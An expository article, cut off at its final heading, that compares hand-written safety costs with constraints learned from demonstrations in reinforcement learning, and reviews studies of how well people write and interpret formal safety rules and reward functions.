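# Auditing learned safety constraints compared with written safety rules

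## Written safety costs and constraints learned from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the return, which is the total reward over a run, as high as possible on average. The reward doesn't protect anything the designers forgot to include in it. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to go round a flower bed. Researchers therefore often add a second number, the cost, which counts harm or danger, and a budget that limits the total cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats this arrangement as a foundation of the field.

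People can write a safety cost themselves in a few lines of code, or they can train a neural network to infer it from recordings of safe behaviour, which spares them from putting the limits into words. Anyone who must approve the finished agent then has either a short text or a large array of numerical weights to examine. The text seems easier to check and to hold somebody to, though how far this is true depends on what each kind of constraint is and what the auditor wants to know.

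### Reward, cost and budget

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the objective in one line, which in a shorter notation reads:

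$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\kappa$$

Here π is the policy and κ is the budget. A run, also called a trajectory, is one complete sequence of states and actions. J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the total reward and total cost of a run, each averaged over all the runs the policy might produce.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between hard and soft constraints with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every run, while a soft constraint applies it only to the average, so a policy that uses 1 unit on nine runs and 21 on the tenth complies. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits average cost to a budget, the size of the budget determines which reading applies. If costs are never negative and the budget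 is zero, practically every run must cost nothing, so any action with a cost is forbidden. With a positive budget, the agent may do something very costly if it does so rarely enough.

Researchers disagree about whether hard or soft constraints suit safety better. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider only hard constraints and argue that this loses little, since safety limits are often hard. Gaurav and colleagues reply, in effect, that when outcomes depend on chance, the probability of a violation usually can't be reduced to zero. In either case, the rule includes both the cost function and the budget, so an auditor who reads only the cost function misses part of it.

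### A cost written in code

Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* is a simulated task on which researchers test safe agents. A robot earns reward in proportion to how much closer it has come to a target since the last step, plus a bonus on arrival. At level 1 of the task there are eight hazards in the way and one vase. OmniSafe (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, contains a function that computes the cost of a position. Without its array handling, it comes to this:

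```
for each hazard:
    d = horizontal distance from robot to hazard
cost = 1 if any d <= 0.2, otherwise 0
```

These lines show that the cost function ignores height. It measures from a single point on the robot, so a leg can extend into a hazard without incurring a cost while the body stays outside. Standing in two hazards at once incurs no more cost than standing in one. The vase incurs no cost, as the task's documentation states; touching or moving vases incurs a cost only at level 2, which has ten of them. Some of these choices may be sensible simplifications and some may be oversights, but a careful reader can find all of them in an afternoon and then ask about them.

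A switch also replaces the flat cost with ten times the depth of the intrusion, so that a robot 0.15 from the centre of a hazard incurs a cost of 0.5 per step and a robot at the centre incurs 2. With a budget of 10, the default setting allows ten steps inside a hazard, wherever the robot is. The other setting allows twenty steps at 0.15 from the centre, or five at the centre. The documentation page *Cost Function*, from another library of this kind, leaves the meaning of a cost to the user and notes that costs of 0 and 1 are common but not required. A budget therefore can't be interpreted without reading the code that computes the costs.

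### Why people learn constraints instead

Some safety constraints are hard to write as short rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a household robot in someone's kitchen. A friend who offers to make toast knows not to break the plates without being told. The robot's owner is just as likely to forget to mention this, and "do not break things" is hard to express mathematically anyway. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, say that in many settings experts cannot express their constraints at all, because the constraints are part of their expertise.

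*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. The right distance to leave from other cars depends on speed, traffic and weather together. A short gap is fine in good weather with slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be longer in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic. A rule that set a fixed number of metres would therefore be wrong in nearly all conditions.

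The example is less decisive than it looks, because people have already written a rule for roughly this situation. In *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, National Highways, which operates England's motorways, tells drivers to keep at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front, at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. A gap set in seconds automatically covers more distance as speed rises, so two seconds is 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 80 metres at 40. The rule still leaves room for judgement, because "at least double" and "up to ten times" are only bounds, and a programmer would have to choose actual numbers within them.

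Gaurav and colleagues trained a network on the same problem, using about a hundred recorded trajectories from German highways. The constraint it learned required 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars at 20 metres per second, and 125 to 150 metres near 40 metres per second, which is three to four seconds of travel throughout. Two rival methods gave 160 to 180 metres at the higher speed. Nobody knows the true constraint those drivers followed, so it is impossible to say which network is right. But when plotted against speed and gap, the constraint from Gaurav and colleagues' network is close to a rule that a person could have written in one sentence.

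### How inverse constraint learning works

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is the name for inferring a constraint from the behaviour of people or programs that obeyed it. Many papers call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The methods differ in their mathematics, but most of them go round the same loop:

1. Assume a nominal reward, that is, a guess at the task the demonstrators were pursuing.
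2. Train a policy to earn as much of that reward as it can under the current constraint. In the first round nothing is forbidden.
3. Compare what the policy does with the demonstrations.
4. Raise the cost of what the policy does and the experts avoid, while keeping the experts' own behaviour within budget.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the policy reproduces the demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues show this on a grid. An agent must find the shortest path from a start square to a goal square, but the expert takes a detour. The first policy goes straight to the goal through a region the expert never entered, so the algorithm marks that region as forbidden. The second policy goes around it, but the expert did not take that path either, so the forbidden region grows. After enough rounds, the best path still allowed is the one the expert took.

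Step 4 assumes that if the experts gave up available reward, a constraint must have stopped them. This is reasonable if the nominal reward is right. But if an expert took a detour to enjoy the view, and the nominal reward doesn't include the view, the algorithm will still forbid the shortcut. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers accept this risk because many combinations of reward and constraint would produce the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward removes one of the two unknowns. Even then, many constraints fit the same demonstrations.

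Liu and colleagues use an example with two paths to show why an algorithm should not simply learn a penalty and subtract it from the reward. The short path goes through a dangerous state and has a reward of 10, while the long path avoids that state and has a reward of 9. Experts always take the long path. A penalty of 1.5 on the dangerous state explains their choice, since it lowers the short path's reward to 8.5. But in a new task where the long path's reward is only 8, the agent takes the short path despite the penalty. A constraint prohibiting the dangerous state would have kept the agent out of it in both tasks. Constraints, whether written or learned, are attractive to auditors partly because they can keep their meaning when somebody changes the reward.

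### From a list of forbidden states to a neural network

In a small grid, the constraint can be a list of forbidden state-action pairs, which the earlier method of Scobee and Sastry builds one pair at a time. A list doesn't work for a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 113 dimensions, so Anwar and colleagues use a neural network instead. The network takes a state and an action and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed, and the cost is one minus the score. Training raises the scores along the experts' runs and lowers them along the current policy's runs. An extra term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than is needed to explain the experts' behavior.

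Anwar and colleagues formally state a hard constraint, which requires a budget of zero, but their training enforces a soft one. The network's score never quite reaches 1, so every action carries a tiny cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero. They therefore set the budget to a very small positive number.

In three tests by Anwar and colleagues, the learned constraints produced policies that matched the expert in both reward and violations. In one, an agent was supposed to drive laps round a track but could get more reward by stepping back and forth on a single tile. In the other two, simulated robots had to stay out of a region behind the starting point, although moving backwards was easier for them. The researchers then transferred the constraint from one of these robots, which had four legs, to a copy with two legs disabled and, after retraining the constraint network on position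 alone, to a different robot with a different task. Agents trained under it again reached expert level. Agents trained under two simpler learned constraints also committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint. The simpler constraints forbade too much, a fault known as over-restriction, which an auditor who counted only violations would have missed.

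Gaurav and colleagues later ran the same method on the four-legged robot and reported that it failed to find a reasonable constraint. Its mean squared error against the true constraint was 0.41, compared with 0.07 for their own method. They acknowledge that the other method may need more careful tuning, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The result is still a concern for anyone who would have to rely on a single training run.

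### Pooling several tasks

Kim and colleagues address over-restriction in ICL, which they describe as a game between two players. One picks a policy that earns reward under the constraint, and the other picks the constraint that best separates this policy from the expert. Common training methods keep some randomness in the policy, so it has a small chance of going anywhere it can reach. The constraint player then does best by forbidding every place the expert did not visit, which fits the demonstrations but makes the constraint useless for the next task.

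Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint, an idea that Chou, Berenson and Ozay had proposed for robots in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). An expert walking to the sink crosses parts of the kitchen that an expert walking to the fridge does not, and each path shows that the places along it are safe. Kim and colleagues tested this with expert runs to ten goals in a maze. The simulated robot could walk through the maze's walls at a cost of 1 per step. A network trained on one goal learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not help. One network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

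Kim and colleagues also prove that if the true constraint is in the class the algorithm searches, enough rounds yield a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. With several tasks, a similar guarantee holds on average for new tasks drawn in the same way. The proof does not require the learned constraint to equal the true one, and the paper calls exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". Exact recovery would take far more data. Under their geometric condition, it requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a ten-by-ten grid with four moves.

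That is a fair position for someone who wants a safe robot, but it is awkward for an auditor because the theorem's guarantee covers only the policies the procedure produces, on tasks like those in training. It does not establish what the network forbids in other cases.

The usual way to learn constraints from demonstrations involves running partly trained policies to see where they go, which could do damage outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning a model of the robot's movements from the safe demonstrations. They use the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert did, and treat that behaviour as probably forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from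 fixed data. However, the forbidden examples are inferred from the reward, not from recorded accidents. The same is true of the usual method, which counts behaviour as unsafe if a reward-seeking policy does it and the experts did not.

Papadopoulos and Vouros train a policy without learning a separate constraint, so there is no constraint for anyone to inspect. They object to methods like that of Anwar and colleagues, which multiply the scores of all the steps in a run. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 multiply to about 0.37, so a run can look dangerous even when none of its steps do. Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm instead estimates how likely a state is to appear in the demonstrations and uses this estimate to lower the value of unfamiliar actions.

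### Four questions for an audit

"Is this constraint trustworthy?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

1. Does the constraint forbid what people meant it to forbid?
2. Does the code or the network compute that constraint?
3. Does the trained policy obey it?
4. Who answers for it?

In the example of the robot among hazards, whether a vase should cost nothing is a question about intent, which testing the code cannot settle. Tests can check whether the code assigns the right cost at a distance of exactly 0.2. They should also check that the cost OmniSafe's function calculates from positions agrees with the cost the simulator reports. Even a correct cost function may train a policy that spends its whole cost budget inside a hazard. The file's copyright line identifies the OmniSafe team as the function's author, but it doesn't establish who would be responsible for a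 warehouse robot trained with it.

With a neural constraint, the first two questions tend to merge. A programmer can check code against the written rule it implements, but a network trained on demonstrations usually has no written rule behind it. The network is then the only full statement of the constraint, so there is no separate rule for it to implement incorrectly. The remaining question is whether it forbids the right things, and the standard for judging that is what the demonstrators had in mind.

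Whether a safety constraint is written or learned, its accuracy is a separate question from whether the policy obeys it. Gaurav and colleagues tested two learned constraints on a simulated two-legged runner. The constraint learned with their own method was much closer to the true one, with an error of 0.05 against 0.35, yet the policy trained under the less accurate constraint behaved more like the expert on average. The results varied too much across five training runs for that ranking to be reliable, but it is fairly clear that a more accurate constraint does not guarantee a better policy.

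Inspection means finding out what a constraint forbids and comparing that with what people intended. A certificate is a proof or a statistical bound, with stated assumptions, that a constraint or a controller has a given property. It can show that a program matches its specification or that a policy stays within budget, even if the constraint forbids entirely the wrong things. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a constraint, answer for it and correct it. For the hazard rule, an auditor would look for whoever chose the 0.2. For a learned gap between cars, the candidates include the drivers in the recordings, the engineer who guessed their nominal reward, the team that trained the network and the company that deployed it. Unless they have agreed beforehand who is responsible, each can say that another is.

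## How well people write and read explicit safety rules

An auditor can point to the 0.2 in the hazard cost and ask why it isn't 0.3. No single weight in a neural network corresponds to a distance in this way, and this is the core of the case for written rules. Spelled out, the argument from explicitness runs as follows:

1. People who want an agent to be safe can state what it must avoid.
2. Someone who reads the statement can tell what it allows and what it forbids.
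3. The code computes what the statement means.
4. Therefore, an auditor can find out what constraint the agent is under by reading the statement.

The argument is valid, but its premises are claims about people and software that could be false. Researchers have tested these claims mostly with rewards and logical formulas, which differ somewhat from the costs and budgets of a constrained Markov decision process.

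### Driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train a simulated or real car. For ten of them, they worked out the reward in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They also developed eight checks for faults in hand-written rewards, and point out that the checks apply equally to cost functions.

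One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those the crash scored higher. To see how this can happen, suppose a car earns 100 points, spread evenly over a trip, and loses 20 for a collision. Neither number looks absurd by itself, but a crash halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car earns nothing.

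Another check finds out how much risk a reward tolerates. It looks for the chance of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here G is the total reward of a trip. If the penalty in the invented example rises to 150, a crash is worth −100 and the two sides are equal at p = 0.5. The reward then favours driving over parking for any car that crashes on fewer than half of its trips, or less than once every 15 kilometres. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at 10 million points, which few people would guess from the formula.

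Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score better by driving than by not driving. Even under the most cautious reward, driving scored better for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.) Designers have a reason to keep penalties mild, because a half-trained car that is penalised heavily for every collision may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

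A constrained Markov decision process avoids this problem because it sets a separate limit on collisions, which progress can't offset. But someone still has to choose that limit, and could set it so high that even a dangerous driver would stay within it.

Thirteen of the 19 publications used rewards both for outcomes, such as arriving without a collision, and for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Written safety rules have the same weakness when they forbid something that is usually but not always dangerous.

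These results partly favour written rules. Knox and colleagues found serious faults with a few lines of arithmetic and without training a car, which is the sort of audit that explicit rules are supposed to allow. However, they note that the same checks work on a learned reward, since comparing two trips requires only their scores. The readable formula then helps explain why the crash scored higher, because a reader can see that 20 points is too little to cancel 50.

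### Experts choosing four numbers

You can't tell from a published reward what its designers were thinking, so Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design one. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and most were doctoral students. The reward was for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

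Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and write a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal directly. Any of the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of the participants added hints meant to guide the agent.

Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward that failed to express the task, meaning that in at least one grid layout, the policy earning the most reward in the long run did worse at staying fed than it should have. Eleven of those 16 rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed only in harder layouts, so a designer who tested only an easy layout would not have noticed the problem.

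One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35, and being both got −1. This is a defensible ranking of situations, but an agent adds up its rewards, so it can collect 0.3 again and again by standing at the water and drinking. That turned out to be the best policy under these rewards. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked situations this way and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. They consider this way of assigning rewards the main cause of the faulty ones.

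A reader could easily make the same mistake by judging each line of a rule separately. In the hazard example, a cost of 1 per step looks like a prohibition, but the budget allows ten such steps.

Designers usually catch faults by trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trying versions until the agent behaved well. But this method can lead designers to fit the reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

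The task was only a game on a grid, and participants had an hour, whereas a company might take months. On the other hand, the goal was stated in a single clear sentence, which is rarely true of real safety goals.

### Stating a rule compared with demonstrating it

People who struggle to write down what they want might do better by showing it. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) compared the two methods with 35 participants, who packed red, green and blue objects into a box on a screen.

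Each participant first saw eight packed boxes that all obeyed the same twelve rules, but was not told the rules. The participant then packed eight more boxes, following whatever patterns they had noticed, and described those patterns in English. After an introduction to a formal language for the positions of objects, the participant wrote the patterns as formulas. An algorithm also inferred formulas in the same language from the eight boxes the participant had packed. It kept rules that all eight boxes obeyed but that randomly packed boxes would be unlikely to obey.

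The shares of participants whose rules included each of the original twelve were as follows:

| What the rules required | Inferred from the participant's boxes | Participant's English | Participant's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours, such as blue north of red | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object fits into a corner made by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
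| Objects stay inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

Averaged over the twelve rules, the inferred formulas included a rule 92% of the time, the English descriptions 61% and the participants' own formulas 28%. The bottom row is the most instructive for safety, because it shows that hardly anyone wrote that the objects belonged inside the box. Presumably this seemed too obvious to mention, just as the friend making toast in Kim and colleagues' kitchen needs no warning about the plates. An auditor who read only the English descriptions would have found nothing false in "blue goes north of red", and could have found the problem only by noticing that a whole rule was missing.

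Cuellar and colleagues also had a computer pack one box using the inferred formulas and a second using the participant's own. On a five-point scale, participants tended to agree that the first box matched the patterns in their demonstrations and to disagree that the second did.

The comparison favours demonstration in several ways. Participants had only just learned the formal language, and the question about matching used their demonstrations as the standard. The box from the inferred formulas was always on the left of the screen, so a bias towards one side could have affected the answers. The table counts missing rules but not unintended extra ones, which correspond to over-restriction. Participants were also reproducing patterns from examples, which may be easier to demonstrate than a safety concern of their own. Even so, the gap between 92% and 28% is large, and unfamiliar notation was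 much less of a problem for the English descriptions.

The algorithm produced formulas that a person could read and dispute, so the experiment is evidence for using demonstrations to draw out rules. None of this supports neural constraints in particular, and the experiment does not show whether a network trained on the same boxes would have captured the twelve rules as well.

### Misread operators

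Formal languages have exact definitions, which removes ambiguity for a computer, but people can still misunderstand those definitions. Linear temporal logic, a common language for rules about order and time, treats a run as a sequence of states and has four main operators. "Always" and "eventually" mean roughly what they mean in English, "next" means in the following state, and "x until y" means that y happens at some point and x holds up to then.

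In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood these operators, using examples such as a panel of coloured lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers in three of their four surveys.

| Participants | Translating formulas into English | Translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
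| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing was therefore about twice as error-prone as reading, even among researchers who had met the logic before.

Many of the errors would matter in a safety rule. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without a time operator applies only to the first state, so the rule "not in a hazard" allows a robot that starts outside a hazard to drive into it. The programmer has to write "always not in a hazard".

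About half the students in 2021, and nine of the eleven in 2022, misread "x until y" by failing to see that it requires y to happen. In this logic, a car that waits forever at a blocked road violates the rule "the car stands still until the road is clear", because the road never becomes clear. Other students wrongly assumed that x must stop when y begins.

Four answers from researchers contained a subtler mistake. Asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, they wrote that the light is eventually on and is always off from the next state onward. But a light that flashes twenty times and then stays off for good also satisfies this formula. The researchers apparently took "eventually" to mean the first time the light comes on, but it can refer to any time the light is on.

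The participants had no software to try their formulas on, and each researcher answered only nine questions, but a larger set of answers shows a similar pattern. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor whose users, about 254 of them, had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% wrong. Confusion about a missing "always" was again the most common error, accounting for 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor steers users towards questions they find difficult, so 23% isn't the error rate for temporal logic in general, but the repeated pattern suggests stable misunderstandings rather than slips.

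### Checking a rule against everything it allows

Besides translating a formula, an auditor has to decide whether anything the rule allows could end badly. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people could do this with rules written in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that handles continuous quantities and time limits.

Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a rule for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and the red players never moved. Participants then chose one of three answers:

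- every plan that obeys the rule wins the game;
- no plan can obey the rule;
- some plan obeys the rule and still loses.

The invented rule "Eventually reach the flag, eventually be at home, and never touch a red player" illustrates the difficulty of spotting gaps in a rule that looks complete. A blue player who starts at home satisfies the second condition before moving, so the player can walk to the flag and stay there.

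Each participant judged 30 cases after practice questions with feedback. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The average score was 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. However, half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so a participant who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, slightly above the average.

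People accepted a rule more often than they rejected it, even when it allowed blue to lose, so their errors leaned in the dangerous direction. Siu and colleagues suspect that people searched for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found a similar but weaker tendency among people judging whether a particular run obeyed a formula.

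Participants preferred the English text, but neither it nor the decision trees produced significantly better scores than the formulas. So participants had more trouble working out consequences than remembering symbols. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but familiarity explained only a small part of the variation in scores. These participants were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

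Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. Participants judged an unfamiliar game for a few dollars, while a professional auditor would know the system and have more to lose from a mistake. Experts in formal methods normally use software for this kind of checking. The score of 45% undermines the claim that readers can tell what a rule allows. But the same participants never judged a neural network, so the results don't show whether they would do better or worse with a network's weights.

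### Understanding a rule without predicting all its consequences

A defender of written rules could reply that the game demanded too much, since people can understand the rules of chess without foreseeing every position those rules permit. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) provides evidence for this reply. Its system lets people search recordings of a trained agent by describing the clip they want, such as one in which a car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another vehicle throughout. The user picks the conditions from drop-down menus, and the software turns them into a temporal logic formula.

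Amitai and colleagues gave forty people recruited online about ten minutes of training, then asked them six multiple-choice questions with four options each. Participants matched queries to video clips or English descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and they did better than chance on all six. In early trials, participants had typed requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were too vague for a formal system, so the researchers gradually restricted the format to menus that people could use reliably.

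The reply is partly right. People without training in logic can understand simple formal statements if the interface is good, and low scores on the capture-the-flag task don't prove otherwise. But matching a description to one clip is much easier than checking every plan a rule allows, and the menus offered only a small part of temporal logic.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers, and both would be serious in a safety audit. Some participants confused being behind a car with being in front of one. Others looked only at the beginning and end of the clip and ignored the conditions that applied throughout it. Safety rules are usually conditions of this kind.

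The chess comparison leaves out much of the auditor's work. Knowing the rules of chess is enough to referee a game, because the referee only judges moves that players have made. Someone who approves a safety rule in advance has to consider behaviour that hasn't happened yet. The defender can still argue that a computer should do that part. Given a formula and a model of the surroundings, software can often search for permitted behaviour that ends in failure and show an example to a person, who then only has to judge that example.

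Some existing tools help people check formulas or build the formulas for them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns dangerous traffic situations into formulas, describes a program that displays what a formula means and generates examples of it. The researchers had backgrounds in logic but still used the program to find where their formulas differed from what they had intended. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), people only label example runs and answer questions in plain language, and the software builds the formula.

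Such tools depend on someone recognising a bad example and on the model including the relevant danger. Greenman and colleagues add that when a system and its formula contain the same mistake, a checker finds no conflict to report.

Training people is the other obvious remedy. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tried to improve people's checking of signal temporal logic with active learning, a standard teaching method. The task remained difficult, as their title indicates (*STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*). Siu also co-wrote the box-packing study, so much of the evidence on how people handle formal rules comes from overlapping teams. An independent replication with professional safety auditors would be more useful than another study of students.

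### Code that departs from the text

Even when a written rule is right and an auditor understands it, the code may compute something else, or its effect may depend on settings that the text leaves out. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers and found that only one fully described the reward, the conditions that ended a trip, the length of a time step and the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. They couldn't have reconstructed the other nine problems in full without corresponding with the papers' researchers.

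Such settings can matter as much as the rule. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the hunger and thirst task with 5,196 different rewards. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other case. It worked well with a discount factor of 0.8 and very badly with 0.99. Across all the rewards, the rankings by agent performance under these two discount factors were almost unrelated. An auditor who had only a reward's four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, could not have predicted whether it would work.

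A mismatch can also arise inside a formal language. Greenman and colleagues asked students for a formula meaning that every state with a red light on must be followed by one with the light off, and then by another with it on. Some wrote this, in a language called Electrum:

```
always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)
```

In English, "after" connects two events, but in Electrum it meant "in the next state" and applied only to what followed it. The software also silently inserted an "and" between adjacent terms. The formula therefore required the light to be on and off at the same time, but the software reported no error.

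Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the board responsible for Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends. The board agreed that the software should insert an "and" only at line breaks, so that the students' formula would produce an error message. The fix was possible because the students' intention was available in English, so somebody could compare it with the formula and find the word that was wrong.

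## What a learned constraint describes

A neural constraint doesn't come with an English sentence explaining what it represents. Suppose an auditor finds that a network forbids a car to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 35 metres from a wall. If the network is meant to show where the walls are, this is a mistake, because there is no wall where the car is. If it is meant to show where a crash has become unavoidable, it may be correct, depending on the brakes. The auditor has to know which of these the network represents before judging whether it is right. The training code only fits a function that separates the experts' behaviour from that of a reward-seeking policy, so it doesn't settle the question.

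### Demonstrations that fit many constraints

ICL has to assume a nominal reward because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. Even if the assumed reward is correct, more than one constraint can fit the behaviour. For example, a delivery robot with no routes through a cellar will stay out of it whether or not entering is forbidden. Kim and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

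Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out exactly which cost functions fit an expert's behaviour. They start from the advantage of an action, which is the reward the expert would gain by taking that action once and then carrying on as usual. If the advantage is positive and the expert still never takes the action, the action must violate the constraint. If the advantage is zero or negative, the expert had no reason to take it anyway, so its absence is no evidence of a prohibition. The cost functions that fit are those of the form

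$$c(s,a)=A(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here A is the advantage of action a in state s, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. There are infinitely many solutions because ζ can be any non-negative function and V can be any function of the state. The last term averages over the possible next states, so the set of solutions also depends on the system's transition probabilities.

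Methods can disagree even when only one number is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods on simulated robots that had to stay above a line at −3. They gave both methods the form of the constraint, leaving only the line's position to estimate. For a two-legged runner, Zhang and colleagues' method estimated −2.98 and an existing method estimated −1.23, which forbids a wide strip of safe ground. For a four-legged robot, their method estimated −2.05 and the existing method estimated −3.99, which allows a strip of forbidden ground. The existing method also had additional, less expert recordings to learn from.

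More demonstrations can fill some of the gaps. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses new start and goal points for demonstrations that reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Such a demonstration could show that the cellar is safe, if somebody has a reason to send the robot there. But no safe demonstration can pass through a state from which a crash is certain, so extra demonstrations can't distinguish such states from the crash.

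### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Control engineers have names for the two things that the network in front of the wall might represent. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as touching the wall. The backward reachable tube (BRT) contains the states from which a given system can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set. In symbols, with F for the failure set:

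$$\text{BRT}(F)=\{s:\ \text{for every control policy, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } F\}$$

A disturbance is anything the controller cannot influence, such as wind or unexpected friction. The BRT includes the failure set because a car already touching the wall can no longer avoid touching it.

For a car that drives straight at a wall and can only brake, the BRT can be calculated with school physics. At speed v and braking rate a, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The table gives this distance for two cars, ignoring the driver's reaction time.

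| Speed | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The written rule "do not hit the wall" and the failure set are the same for both cars, but the BRTs differ. At 20 metres per second and 35 metres from the wall, the car with strong brakes can stop with 10 metres to spare, while the car with weak brakes is certain to crash. A constraint that matched the BRT would allow this state for the first car and forbid it for the second. An auditor who compared both constraints with the written rule would wrongly call the second one over-restrictive, because the car with weak brakes must brake before it reaches this state.

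The two columns could also describe one car on two road surfaces, so a BRT learned on dry asphalt may be wrong for the same car in the rain.

A written rule can also describe something like a BRT. National Highways' two-second rule forbids situations that aren't yet collisions, and its gaps are longer for wet roads. A reader can see from the wording that the rule depends on the road surface, but if a learned constraint assumes dry asphalt, that assumption isn't written out in the network's weights.

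### Why safe demonstrations lead to the larger set

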